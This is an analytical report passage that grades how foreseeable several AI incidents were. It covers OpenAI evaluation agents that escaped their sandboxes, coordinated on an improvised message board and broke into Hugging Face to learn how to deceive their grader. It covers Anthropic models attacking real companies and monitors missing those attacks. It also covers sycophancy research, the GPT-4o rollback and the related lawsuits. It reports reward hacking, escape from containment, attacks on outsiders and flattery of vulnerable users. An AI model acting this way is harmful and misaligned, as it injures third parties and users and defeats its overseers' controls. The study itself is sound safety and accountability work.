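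The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated environments that were supposed to keep them off the internet. They could install software through a shared internal package server, and according to OpenAI's technical report, agents reached the internet through that server on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, by exploiting flaws in its systems and using login credentials they had found exposed online. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI didn't connect its agents with the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had announced it.

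METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) was written by two METR staff and a researcher from the non-profit Redwood Research. It reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised on the package server. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

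OpenAI's first public account, in July, described the agents as looking for secret information they could use to cheat. METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked and how to fool it. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to generate the flag for any task, but they believed the grader would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI hadn't implemented that check, so the agents could have earned full marks by submitting the flags.

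The difference in motive changes the strategy's label from "obtaining the answer" to "deceiving the grader". It hardly affects the strategy's grade under the test, because in both cases the agents left the permitted scope to earn a score they couldn't earn honestly.

### The tasks no model had solved

Wang and colleagues had warned in May that some failures might come from flaws that can't be exploited, "where success is impossible". For example, a flaw may only let an attacker crash a program. In their experiments, 239 tasks were solved. The researchers couldn't tell which of the other 659 were impossible and which were just very hard. According to *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, the benchmark's creators later estimated by email that 60% to 70% of the tasks are solvable in the standard configuration, which leaves 30% to 40% impossible.

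After the incident, OpenAI went through its own results. Across many attempts, no model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. Those 198 tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, while the other 700 made up 7%. Per task, the ratio is

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as a solved one to be mentioned on the board. Rounding alone could put the true figure anywhere from 44 to 51. If OpenAI counted every mention of a task rather than each task once, 47 is a ratio of mentions, and a few agents that posted often could have inflated it.

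The ratio also combines the effects of task difficulty and working time. An agent that solves its task can stop, while one that can't has more time to explore, and OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they worked. Time alone probably doesn't explain a gap this large, but nobody has published figures that would separate the two effects.

Unsolved tasks are also not the same as impossible ones. If 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible, that is between 269 and 359 tasks, well above the 198 that went unsolved. The most likely explanation is the missing check, because an agent that captured a flag through some other flaw would still have received credit. OpenAI's 700 solved tasks may therefore include 70 to 160 that nobody could solve as intended.

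OpenAI produced the 93% figure after the attack, so it can't count as advance notice. The warning in May can be treated as notice, especially since OpenAI and Anthropic researchers helped write the paper.

### What OpenAI knew on 7 July

OpenAI made the most important decision on 7 July, when it restarted its cybersecurity evaluations after a security problem on the same package server. The table separates what happened before that date from what people at OpenAI appear to have known at the time.

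| Date in 2026 | What happened | Did OpenAI know then? |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | A training agent that couldn't open the files for its task tried to get online through the package server, and failed | Apparently not |
| 12–13 May | Training agents left notes on the server asking one another for missing files | Apparently not |
| 26 May | Agents got online and used exposed credentials to write to Hugging Face | In part: around then, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
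| 27 June | Suspicious network activity set off an alert | Yes: responders traced it to ExploitGym agents using the server as a message board, and advised that the run didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | After the server failed, responders found signs of a takeover with administrator rights | Yes, though the leaders responsible for incident response didn't see the significance of the message board |

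OpenAI responded on 5 and 6 July by rebuilding the server, removing the credentials that all the agents had shared, and blocking the flaw they had used. These repairs blocked one way out without addressing the broader class of strategy. The agents still had tasks they couldn't solve, plenty of time and a shared server, and within about a day they had found another way out.

Training had also rewarded this kind of behaviour. In one case, OpenAI asked an agent to publish a post with a particular time on a mock social media site that had no function for setting it. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and earned the reward. OpenAI later reviewed past training and found that such out-of-scope probing had increased during one of the runs that produced the main model in the attack. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed about the same, but more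 serious kinds had increased sharply.

OpenAI measured these trends only in retrospect. It could already monitor models' written reasoning, but it had mostly done so for its staff's use of coding agents and not for research runs. The rise in probing was therefore discoverable (grade 4) before July. It is harder to judge how clearly a monitor would have shown the rise in June, because the later reviewers knew what to look for and had improved their methods. Anthropic has since added some support for a link with training. Its deliberately reward-hacking model, Hacker-Opus, attacked a simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while none of eight production models did.

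On the evidence available on 7 July, the grades come out as follows.

| What is graded | Grade | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy class: leaving the permitted scope to pass a task | 1. Observed | Agents in the same evaluation had just done it |
| Severity: a serious attack on another organisation | 3. Derivable | Follows from the agents' known abilities and known routes out |
| Coordination between agents | 1. Observed | Responders had identified the message board in June |
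| Exact path | 5. None of these | It ran through flaws that nobody had known about, in several companies' systems |

The severity grade is the most open to dispute. The derivation begins with agents that had taken over a server between them and the internet. Some agents had already got online without permission. OpenAI was about to launch tens of thousands more, with safeguards off, on tasks that taught them to attack software. From these facts, someone could have concluded that an agent that got out might attack any outside system that seemed useful. OpenAI could fairly reply that until then the known damage had been to its own equipment, and that the link looks obvious only in hindsight. But even if one rejects the derivation, the severity was discoverable, because OpenAI's logs from May recorded agents using other people's credentials on Hugging Face.

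Grade 1 for coordination covers agents sharing information through an improvised board, but not the large-scale organisation that developed from it. METR describes an agent that assigned work to hundreds of others, and agents that agreed to ruin their own chances in experiments to benefit the group. OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of automated agents mounting an unauthorised attack. Organisation on that scale is closer to grade 5.

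### Was it a rare confluence?

OpenAI attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, models that persisted for a very long time, and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. On this view, a developer might know about each of these and still not expect them to occur together.

The opposing argument is that each ingredient was already documented. Wang and colleagues had published the warning about impossible tasks. They had also reported that GPT-5.5 captured 90 of its 210 flags by unintended routes, and that agents sometimes decided the given flaw was useless and looked for others. OpenAI had deliberately trained the research model for persistence, and staff had seen the message board. This argument also has a weakness, because attacking a test machine by the wrong route is very different from attacking another company.

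The combination was less rare than it would have been if its parts were independent. METR found that impossible tasks led agents to search for ways to cheat, and that this search led them to the package server, where they came across other agents. Large budgets gave them time to do all this.

The number of agents also matters, because an action that is unlikely for any one agent can be likely to happen at least once among many, just as a rare hack is likely to turn up somewhere in a long training run. If each of 20,000 agents had a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a message board, the chance that at least one would do so is about 86%. One agent was enough, because others could then find the board and join. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part in the attack.

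OpenAI's description might have been fair in April, but it is hard to defend by 7 July, because OpenAI had already observed the same benchmark, a message board and agents capable of taking over a server together in the June run. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. It estimates that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

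### What outsiders could establish

The METR and Redwood researchers spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' full written reasoning. This was enough to establish which agents took part, how they organised themselves and what goals they stated. The agents often recognised that the attack was out of scope and joined anyway.

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse most of the material. They caught it making errors and adopting the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and METR couldn't rule out that it had misled them. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of the agents' actions, though the fakes the researchers found were small tests. The researchers couldn't question the main model because OpenAI had cut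 off access to it after the incident.

The agreed scope was a bigger limitation for judging foreseeability. It excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and internal investigation had worked. The evidence that OpenAI had seen the warning signs therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI. These admissions are believable because a company has little reason to invent warnings it missed, but outsiders can't tell whether there were other warnings.

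Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI also left out the prompt it gave the agents. METR says the instructions clearly limited them to the given flaw, but without the wording, outsiders can't judge whether stating more plainly which systems were off limits might have helped.

### Anthropic's four incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reported on 30 July that it had found three incidents in a search of about 141,000 evaluation transcripts. It found a fourth in August. A wider search of 481 million transcripts turned up nothing else as serious.

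The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises that required them to break into a fictional company's systems and retrieve a flag. According to the prompts, they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the real internet reachable. None of the prompts listed which systems were in scope. One outside partner had built all the exercises, so Anthropic's spring audit of its own training environments might not have covered them.

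| Model | What it did | How the session ended |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6, January 2026 | Broke into an outside organisation's machine and read one person's personal information | It used up its token budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one; in the worst run, it copied user data and deleted an account | The company's system stopped responding |
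| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated systems after deciding that it was on a replica of the whole internet | It realised the target was real and stopped |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used a leaked credential to enter a security company's database | It ran out of time |

In the January run, an impossible task again came before the attack, but this time the model had caused the problem by accidentally making its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task eight times, but another configuration error kept the session going, and it then began exploring.

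Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models repeatedly wrote that they were in a simulation, but it later withdrew that judgement. When its researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident one piece at a time, the copies classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly acknowledged such evidence in about 1% of its actions. Anthropic concluded that the model had explained away evidence that got in the way of its task, which it calls biased reasoning. It calls the other fault recklessness, meaning a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task.

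Anthropic says its testing did not anticipate the incidents, and also that they are not a new kind of misalignment. These statements are compatible. Anthropic had seen milder forms of both faults, such as when an earlier model, Mythos Preview, searched a computer's running processes for users' credentials. But its behavioural tests had never put a model in a situation like these, so it had not seen how much harm the behaviour could do.

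### Grading Anthropic's incidents

The test applies to Anthropic's decision to run these exercises without confirming that they were isolated. Anthropic made that decision repeatedly over several months, so the first incident and the Mythos 5 incident get separate grades.

| What is graded | January run | Mythos 5 run |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy class: ignoring a task's limits to get the result | 2. Documented | 1. Observed |
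| Severity: harm to real outsiders | 4. Discoverable | 4. Discoverable |
| Coordination between agents | None occurred | None occurred |
| Exact path | 5. None of these | 3. Derivable in outline, 5 in detail |

The January class gets a 2 because METR had reported o3's cheating the previous June, though on software tasks, not hacking exercises. By the time of the Mythos 5 run, Anthropic had its own evidence from Mythos Preview.

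The reckless behaviour hurt people only because the exercise had an internet connection, which Anthropic believed didn't exist. A quick attempt to load a web page might not have revealed the connection, because Mythos 5 got online with credentials it found inside the exercise. But it did so by its 30th action out of nearly 1,900, so a tester trying to get out would probably have found the same route with modest effort.

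Reading the January transcript would have taken even less work. It recorded a model attacking a real organisation, and the internal research model later got out by the same route. If someone had read it at the time, the severity of the three later incidents would have been grade 1, and repairing the connection might have prevented at least one of them. However, a person or a well-designed program would have had to read it. When Anthropic tested one of its existing monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's reasoning about a simulation led it to treat the actions as harmless. With that reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half.

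The exact path is usually the least foreseeable part of such an incident, but two of these cases are exceptions. A document in the Mythos 5 exercise mentioned that someone at the fictional company regularly installed a software package that nobody had registered in the public repository. Anthropic thinks publishing a package under that name may have been the intended solution. Anyone who read the document and knew the internet was reachable could have predicted the plan, though not the long search for an email address that followed. In the Opus 4.7 case, a web search for the fictional company's name would probably have found the real one.

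Anthropic's search for a cause in training was less conclusive than OpenAI's. Mild forms of biased reasoning appeared in about 2% to 3% of Mythos 5's training episodes, but they didn't increase as training went on. In about 1 episode in 4,000, the model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. Many of these episodes came from faulty computer-use tasks with no available solution. This resembles OpenAI's finding, but it doesn't show that the faulty tasks caused the attacks.

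For decisions made since this assessment, the class is clearly grade 1. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. The rates in real use are likely to be much lower, because the test tried to provoke such behaviour and the models correctly identified it as a simulation. But Anthropic can no longer say that it hasn't tested this situation.

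The assessment did not cover a separate case from July, in which the UK AI Security Institute was testing Mythos 5. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since judged the model's behaviour severe, because it created fake identities and submitted malicious code on the software-hosting site GitHub. Anthropic's finding that the models did not try to hide what they were doing therefore applies to the four incidents and not to Mythos 5 in general.

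METR has also agreed to investigate the four incidents for an initial eight weeks, but it doesn't appear to have published any findings by early December 2026. It has wider access than it had at OpenAI, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees who can share confidential information, so it may be able to find out whether anyone at Anthropic had noticed the January attack before August. If someone had, the severity of the later incidents would count as observed rather than discoverable.

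## Applying the test to models trained on user approval

When a developer trains a chatbot on its users' ratings, the chatbot can earn higher ratings by flattering users, misleading them or keeping them talking. Researchers had described these strategies before OpenAI released an overly agreeable version of ChatGPT in April 2025, so it is fairly easy to judge whether developers could have foreseen them. It is much harder to tell whether the strategies caused the deaths and breakdowns described in dozens of lawsuits.

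### From reply to reward

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to quit their job and open a café, reads the answer, and presses thumbs up or thumbs down. The rating depends on what the user can see, what they believe and how they feel, and the reply affects all of these. As a causal diagram, the route is

reply → user's beliefs and mood → approval → reward.

A user who asks a model about their plan to open a café rates the reply within seconds, but the café will take a year or more to succeed or fail. The user also asked because they couldn't judge the plan themselves. The developer hopes to reward good advice, but the rating therefore mostly reflects whether the user enjoyed reading the reply. If encouragement earns a thumbs-up more often than criticism does, training will reinforce encouragement for good and bad plans alike.

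Training on user approval rewards misleading the user for a similar reason. If a chatbot fails at a task and the user can't see the failure, the user will rate a false report of success higher than an honest apology.

If the reward depends on how long people stay or how often they return, a model gets more of it by keeping them talking. Even developers who don't train on usage select for the same behaviour, only more slowly, if they compare two versions of a model on real users and release the one that people use more.

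### What researchers had published by the end of 2024

Researchers call a model sycophantic if it tells users what they want to hear, for example by confirming their beliefs. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) credits Perez and colleagues (2022) and Sharma and colleagues (2023) with demonstrating sycophancy in language models. Both studies gave some evidence that training on human ratings contributed, but it remained unclear how much of the sycophancy came from that training and how much from the text that models learn from first. Wen and colleagues (2024) found that training on ratings can also lead models to mislead their raters, and confirmed the effect with real people.

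Williams and colleagues tested what happens when a model is trained on ratings from users. They started with Llama 3 8B, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users in conversations covering four kinds of use and rated its replies. The researchers trained it on the good and bad ratings, then repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped improving.

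| Setting | What earned a good rating | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for something harmful the user wanted to do | Encourage it, even if it involved drugs or violence |
| Booking a ticket with a faulty tool | Not mentioning the error | Say the booking had worked, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on whether to try something risky, such as smoking | The user tried it and had a good experience | Leave out the drawbacks |
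| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

The original model behaved well in almost all of these conversations but learned the harmful behaviour within a few rounds. Models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, did the same.

In the therapy setting, the researchers then described most users as independent and the rest as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Only the gullible or dependent users rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when they made up 2% of users, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and give everyone else appropriate advice. It still did so when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

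Training on user approval favours giving validation only to vulnerable users because this raises the average approval rate. Suppose good advice earns a thumbs-up from 80% of ordinary users and 30% of vulnerable ones, while validation earns one from 20% of ordinary users and 90% of vulnerable ones. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a model that gives everyone good advice has an approval rate of 79.0%, and one that validates everyone has a rate of 21.4%. A model that gives ordinary users good advice and validates vulnerable ones gets 80.2%. A developer watching only the average would see a gain of 1.2 percentage points over the first model and might take it for a small improvement in quality.

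The obvious safeguards worked poorly. Mixing in standard safety data, even as 75% of the training examples, reduced the harmful behaviour only a little, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In the booking setting, this stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to steer users away from making them instead.

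Public tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed no change after training, and no difference at all for the model trained with 2% vulnerable users. Reviewing the model's replies to its training prompts worked better when the harm was obvious. Only the developer can do this review, because outsiders don't have the prompts.

The researchers used simulated users in settings where they expected trouble, and they concede that the setup for risky advice was unrealistic. They argue that the results matter as long as a small share of real users would rate harmful replies highly, which is hard to dispute. The experiment is weaker evidence of how strong the effect would be in a commercial product, where approval is only one of several rewards. But it gave developers very specific notice of the risk. From November 2024, a developer planning to train on thumbs-up data could read what such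 training might teach a model to do to its most vulnerable users.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

Five months later, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong. The company trains its models on several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. For this update, it added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes they together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

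A weighted average can tip in this way quite suddenly. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.7, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.8. If ratings make up a share *w* of the total reward, flattery scores higher when

0.3*w* > 0.1(1 − *w*),

which means when *w* is above 25%. At 20%, the honest reply still wins by 0.74 to 0.72. At 30%, it loses by 0.71 to 0.73. OpenAI hasn't published its actual weights, so outsiders can't tell how close to such a threshold it was.

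Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good. So did its A/B test, which compared ratings and usage from a small number of users trying the new version with those for the old one. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI's published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no launch test for it. It chose to follow the users' ratings over the testers' impressions.

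The A/B test was weak evidence for this purpose because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up data that OpenAI had just added to the reward. If training teaches a model to win approval by flattery, the flattery will also score well on a test that measures approval. OpenAI had no hidden grader here, and the testers were the closest thing to one.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see the problem, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

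The grades below apply to the decision to launch on 24 April.

| What is graded | Grade | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy class: telling users what they want to hear | 2. Documented, and perhaps 1 | Studies from 2022 onwards; OpenAI had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while" |
| Size of the shift | 4. Discoverable | A simple sycophancy test would probably have revealed it |
| Severity: encouraging harmful impulses and false beliefs | 2. Documented | Williams and colleagues, in simulation |
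| Singling out vulnerable users | 2. Documented | The same experiment, though nobody has shown that this update did it |
| Exact replies | 5. None of these | They depended on what each user wrote |

OpenAI doesn't say whether it discussed the risk because it had seen it or only because it thought it possible, so it's unclear whether the class deserves a 1. The small model with simulated users is comparable to ChatGPT in that the training signal was very similar and people did bring personal crises to ChatGPT. One could still argue that the two are too different and move the severity to grade 3. OpenAI says it hadn't made personal advice a primary focus because such use was less common a year earlier. That explains its priorities, but its safety tests already included questions about suicide and health, so it knew that users asked them.

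Assigning grade 4 to the size of the shift needs some care, because public sycophancy tests missed the models that Williams and colleagues trained. But the change in GPT-4o was much broader than behaviour aimed at 2% of users, and OpenAI noticed it within three days of release. An engineer could have written a hundred prompts describing plainly bad plans and counted how often each version praised them. For any OpenAI launch after 28 April 2025, the class is clearly grade 1, and OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over such behaviour even when A/B results look good.

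### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Lawsuits over chatbot harm had begun before the update. Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he started using Character.AI, an app in which chatbots play characters, and he died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. In May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of her claims go ahead. A judge at that stage must assume the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the court made no findings about what caused Sewell's death.

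The defendants argued that they owed Sewell no duty of care because they had no special relationship with him. Garcia replied that they owed him a duty because they controlled the app and because they had created a foreseeable risk. The judge found no authority for treating control of an app like a hospital's custody of a patient, but accepted the second argument. Under Florida law, a duty arises from any activity that creates "a generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others", provided the defendant can control the risk. Garcia had alleged that the defendants knew of the dangers, including that Google staff had worried before the app's launch about users reading too much meaning into a chatbot's words.

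This is close to the broad approach to duty that Abungu recommends. The judge didn't ask whether anyone could have predicted these conversations with this boy, and left the narrower questions for later.

The defendants also argued that the app was not a product, which would defeat the product liability claims. The judge held that it was a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks and the characters' human mannerisms, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. A model trained on approval is hard to classify under this distinction, because the training objective is a design choice but the harm reaches the user entirely through words. The judge didn't discuss how the developer rewarded the model, so didn't have to settle this.

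The defendants argued mainly that the constitutional protection of free speech barred the whole case. The judge was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that a language model's output is speech. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by the free-speech organisation FIRE, calls the judge's analysis cursory. Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* warns that early wins like this one may give plaintiffs false hope. The defendants agreed in January 2026 to settle, so no jury will decide whether Garcia's allegations were true.

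### The suits against OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT gave him detailed help with his suicide and advised him not to tell his parents about an earlier attempt (Fortune, 2025). They blame GPT-4o's human-like manner and sycophancy, and call his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices". Their amended complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc.*, claims defective design and failure to warn, under both strict liability and negligence.

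Adam died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the update that OpenAI withdrew. The new thumbs-up signal therefore can't explain his death, and his parents have to show that earlier versions of GPT-4o were already dangerous. According to Futurism, they also allege that OpenAI relaxed its guidance on conversations about self-harm in May 2024 and again in February 2025. Proving that may help them more than the sycophancy claim, because a company chooses its written instructions directly, while a strategy like sycophancy emerges in training.

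OpenAI denied responsibility in its November 2025 answer to the complaint. It attributed the death at least partly to Adam's misuse of ChatGPT, including "unforeseeable" use, and said that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. The foreseeability argument is weak if OpenAI means that nobody could expect a distressed teenager to confide in a chatbot. The chatbot's messages urging him to seek help matter more for breach and causation, where a jury would have to weigh them against the rest of the conversations.

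Allan Brooks's case is closer to what the research predicted. ChatGPT allegedly persuaded him over several weeks that he had made a mathematical breakthrough with implications for national security. His complaint, the Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025), calls the harm the foreseeable consequence of a decision to cut back safety testing. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined the chat logs and found that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%.

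An unnamed woman alleges in a lawsuit that ChatGPT fed the delusions of a man who was stalking her. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*, she says OpenAI called her report of the abuse "extremely serious and troubling" but took no further action. If that is true, the company had a direct warning about a particular user, so the research on sycophancy hardly matters.

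In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its complaint, *Office of the Attorney General v. OpenAI Global, LLC* (2026), calls sycophancy a design feature meant to keep people talking so that OpenAI gains training data and sells more subscriptions. As evidence, it cites the Adler figures and a *Washington Post* analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT said "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That ratio is hard to interpret without knowing how often "yes" was the right answer.

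OpenAI describes the April behaviour as unintended, while Florida alleges that OpenAI set out to manipulate its users. A negligence claim doesn't require intent. If training on approval foreseeably produces flattery, a developer can be careless about it without wanting it. Florida does need to show intent for its stronger charge of deliberate manipulation, and so far the public evidence for that is thin.

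Eight more states sued on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the suits share lawyers and long identical passages. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, and they present sycophancy as evidence that the company manipulated users and built up their dependence. They also say that the harms were foreseeable, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), but foreseeability matters less to a claim about misleading advertising than to a negligence claim.

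*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes OpenAI's public reply that no system can be perfect and that it has built industry-leading protections for different ages. OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026. Many of the states' allegations may concern earlier events, though the states doubt that the current version is any safer.

The private cases are moving slowly. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counted 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI on 1 December, while the nine states are suing in their own courts.

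### Why flattery is harder to judge than a coding hack

A developer can lock a test file so that a coding model can't edit it, but it can't keep a chatbot from affecting users' beliefs and moods, because that is much of what a chatbot is for. The developer can only reduce how much a user's mood affects the reward, for example by giving approval less weight, asking for ratings weeks later, or having someone with the relevant facts check the advice. OpenAI said after the rollback that it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with the café owner, who will eventually find out whether the plan was sound. It may not help with a user who has become dependent on the chatbot and is still satisfied with it.

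The user who rates a response is also the person who gets hurt, often long afterwards. Adam Raine's conversations with ChatGPT began about seven months before his death. A short A/B test can't detect harm that develops so slowly, and it may miss rare harm too. If a new version would seriously harm 1 user in 100,000, a test on 50,000 people has a 61% chance of including no one who would be harmed. Among 500 million weekly users, the same rate would mean 5,000 people harmed. Any such users who did take part in the test might well have pressed thumbs up.

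Causation is harder to establish too. Logs record a model's edits to a test, but when a lonely person becomes lonelier over months of talking to a chatbot, the logs record only the conversation. Florida's complaint cites a four-week study by the MIT Media Lab, in which people who spent more time each day with ChatGPT were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on chatbots. This correlation can't show whether heavy use made people lonely or lonely people used ChatGPT more.

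Courts are also reluctant to award negligence damages for many of these injuries. Brooks says he suffered financial, reputational and emotional harm, none of it physical. Ramakrishnan argues that courts should extend the duty of care to economic and emotional injuries when a model acts much like a person committing a serious wrong. The false booking might qualify because it resembles fraud, but excessive praise for a café plan probably wouldn't.

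Finally, people value much of what training on approval rewards. Warmth and encouragement can be what someone needs, so losing them would be part of the burden, in the Hand formula, of a precaution that made every reply blunt. A developer can still distinguish some of the harm from the help by giving the model the same café plan twice, once from a user who loves it and once from a user who doubts it. The tone of the two replies may reasonably differ. But if the model's estimate of the café's chances also differs, the user's attitude is influencing the estimate, because the plan is the same.

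## Judging a developer's diligence after harm has occurred

When a court, regulator or auditor asks what a developer could have foreseen, everybody involved already knows the outcome. That knowledge makes the harm look more predictable than it was, and telling people to ignore the outcome doesn't reliably help. Records from before the harm would help more, but the threat of lawsuits gives developers a reason not to make them.

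### Hindsight bias

Psychologists call this effect hindsight bias. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), Fischhoff gave students in Israel short descriptions of unfamiliar events and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. One event was a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some students read only the description. The others also read that one of the four outcomes had happened. Different groups read different outcomes, so most of the reported outcomes were false.

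Students who read no ending gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2%. In all 24 comparisons of this kind, students who were told an outcome had happened rated it as more likely, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Fischhoff then asked other students to answer as if they didn't know the ending, and the average rise was still 9.2 points.

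Attempts to repeat this work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a register of replications, lists one successful replication and two failed ones. The successful replication, with 890 people, found a gap of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference among 431 people in Brazil, and a gap of only 0.12 when they pooled all their comparisons. So the size of the effect is uncertain, at least when people read about events that don't matter to them.

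The experiment in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) was much closer to a negligence trial. Seventy-six Stanford students heard a recorded case about a city that had built a drawbridge. The city could employ an operator through the winter, for $100,000 a year, to raise the bridge if ice or debris threatened to cause a flood. A flood would cost $1 million, so under the Hand formula the operator was worth hiring if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10%.

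One group of students heard the evidence at a planning hearing, before any flood, and 24% of them chose to hire an operator. A second group heard nearly identical evidence at a trial, after the city had decided against an operator and a flood had damaged a bakery, and 57.7% held the city liable. For a third group, the judge also warned about hindsight and asked the students to imagine how events might have gone differently, and 56.0% still held the city liable.

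Each group in Kamin and Rachlinski's study had only about 25 students, who decided alone and heard nothing about the burden of proof. A trial may also make people more inclined to blame someone than a planning meeting does. Still, the gap between the groups is large, and Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* describes the same bias in judges. Conklin (2022), in *I Knew It All Along*, is more hopeful about instructing jurors in advance. Kamin and Rachlinski suspect that their warning failed because nobody had to act on it. In the studies where such exercises did reduce the bias, people had to give reasons why other outcomes could have happened. A court could require jurors to do the same on a verdict form.

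The outcome isn't always irrelevant, though. According to *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, an outcome can be evidence about the quality of a decision, and courts deal with such evidence inconsistently. Suppose a reviewer thinks it equally likely that a training run carried a 1% or a 20% risk of serious harm. If the harm then happens, the probability that the risk was 20% rises to

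0.20 / (0.20 + 0.01) ≈ 95%.

This is sound reasoning about how risky the run was, but the developer didn't have that observation when it started the run. The reviewer still has to find a fact available at the time that would have distinguished a 20% risk from a 1% risk.

### Re-reading old transcripts

Knowing the outcome also changes which details seem important. One detail in Fischhoff's account of the war was that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. On a seven-point scale, students rated its relevance at 5.78 if they had read that the British won and 4.11 if they had read that the Gurkhas won. An engineer who knows about the attack on Hugging Face has the same problem when reading OpenAI's logs from June 2026, because the agents' message board now looks like the most important thing in them.

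Hindsight is most likely to distort judgments at grades 3 and 4 of the five-grade scale, where a reviewer has to imagine what a competent person would have worked out or found. Grades 1 and 2 are safer because a log entry or a published paper has a date, though a reviewer can still exaggerate how clear it was.

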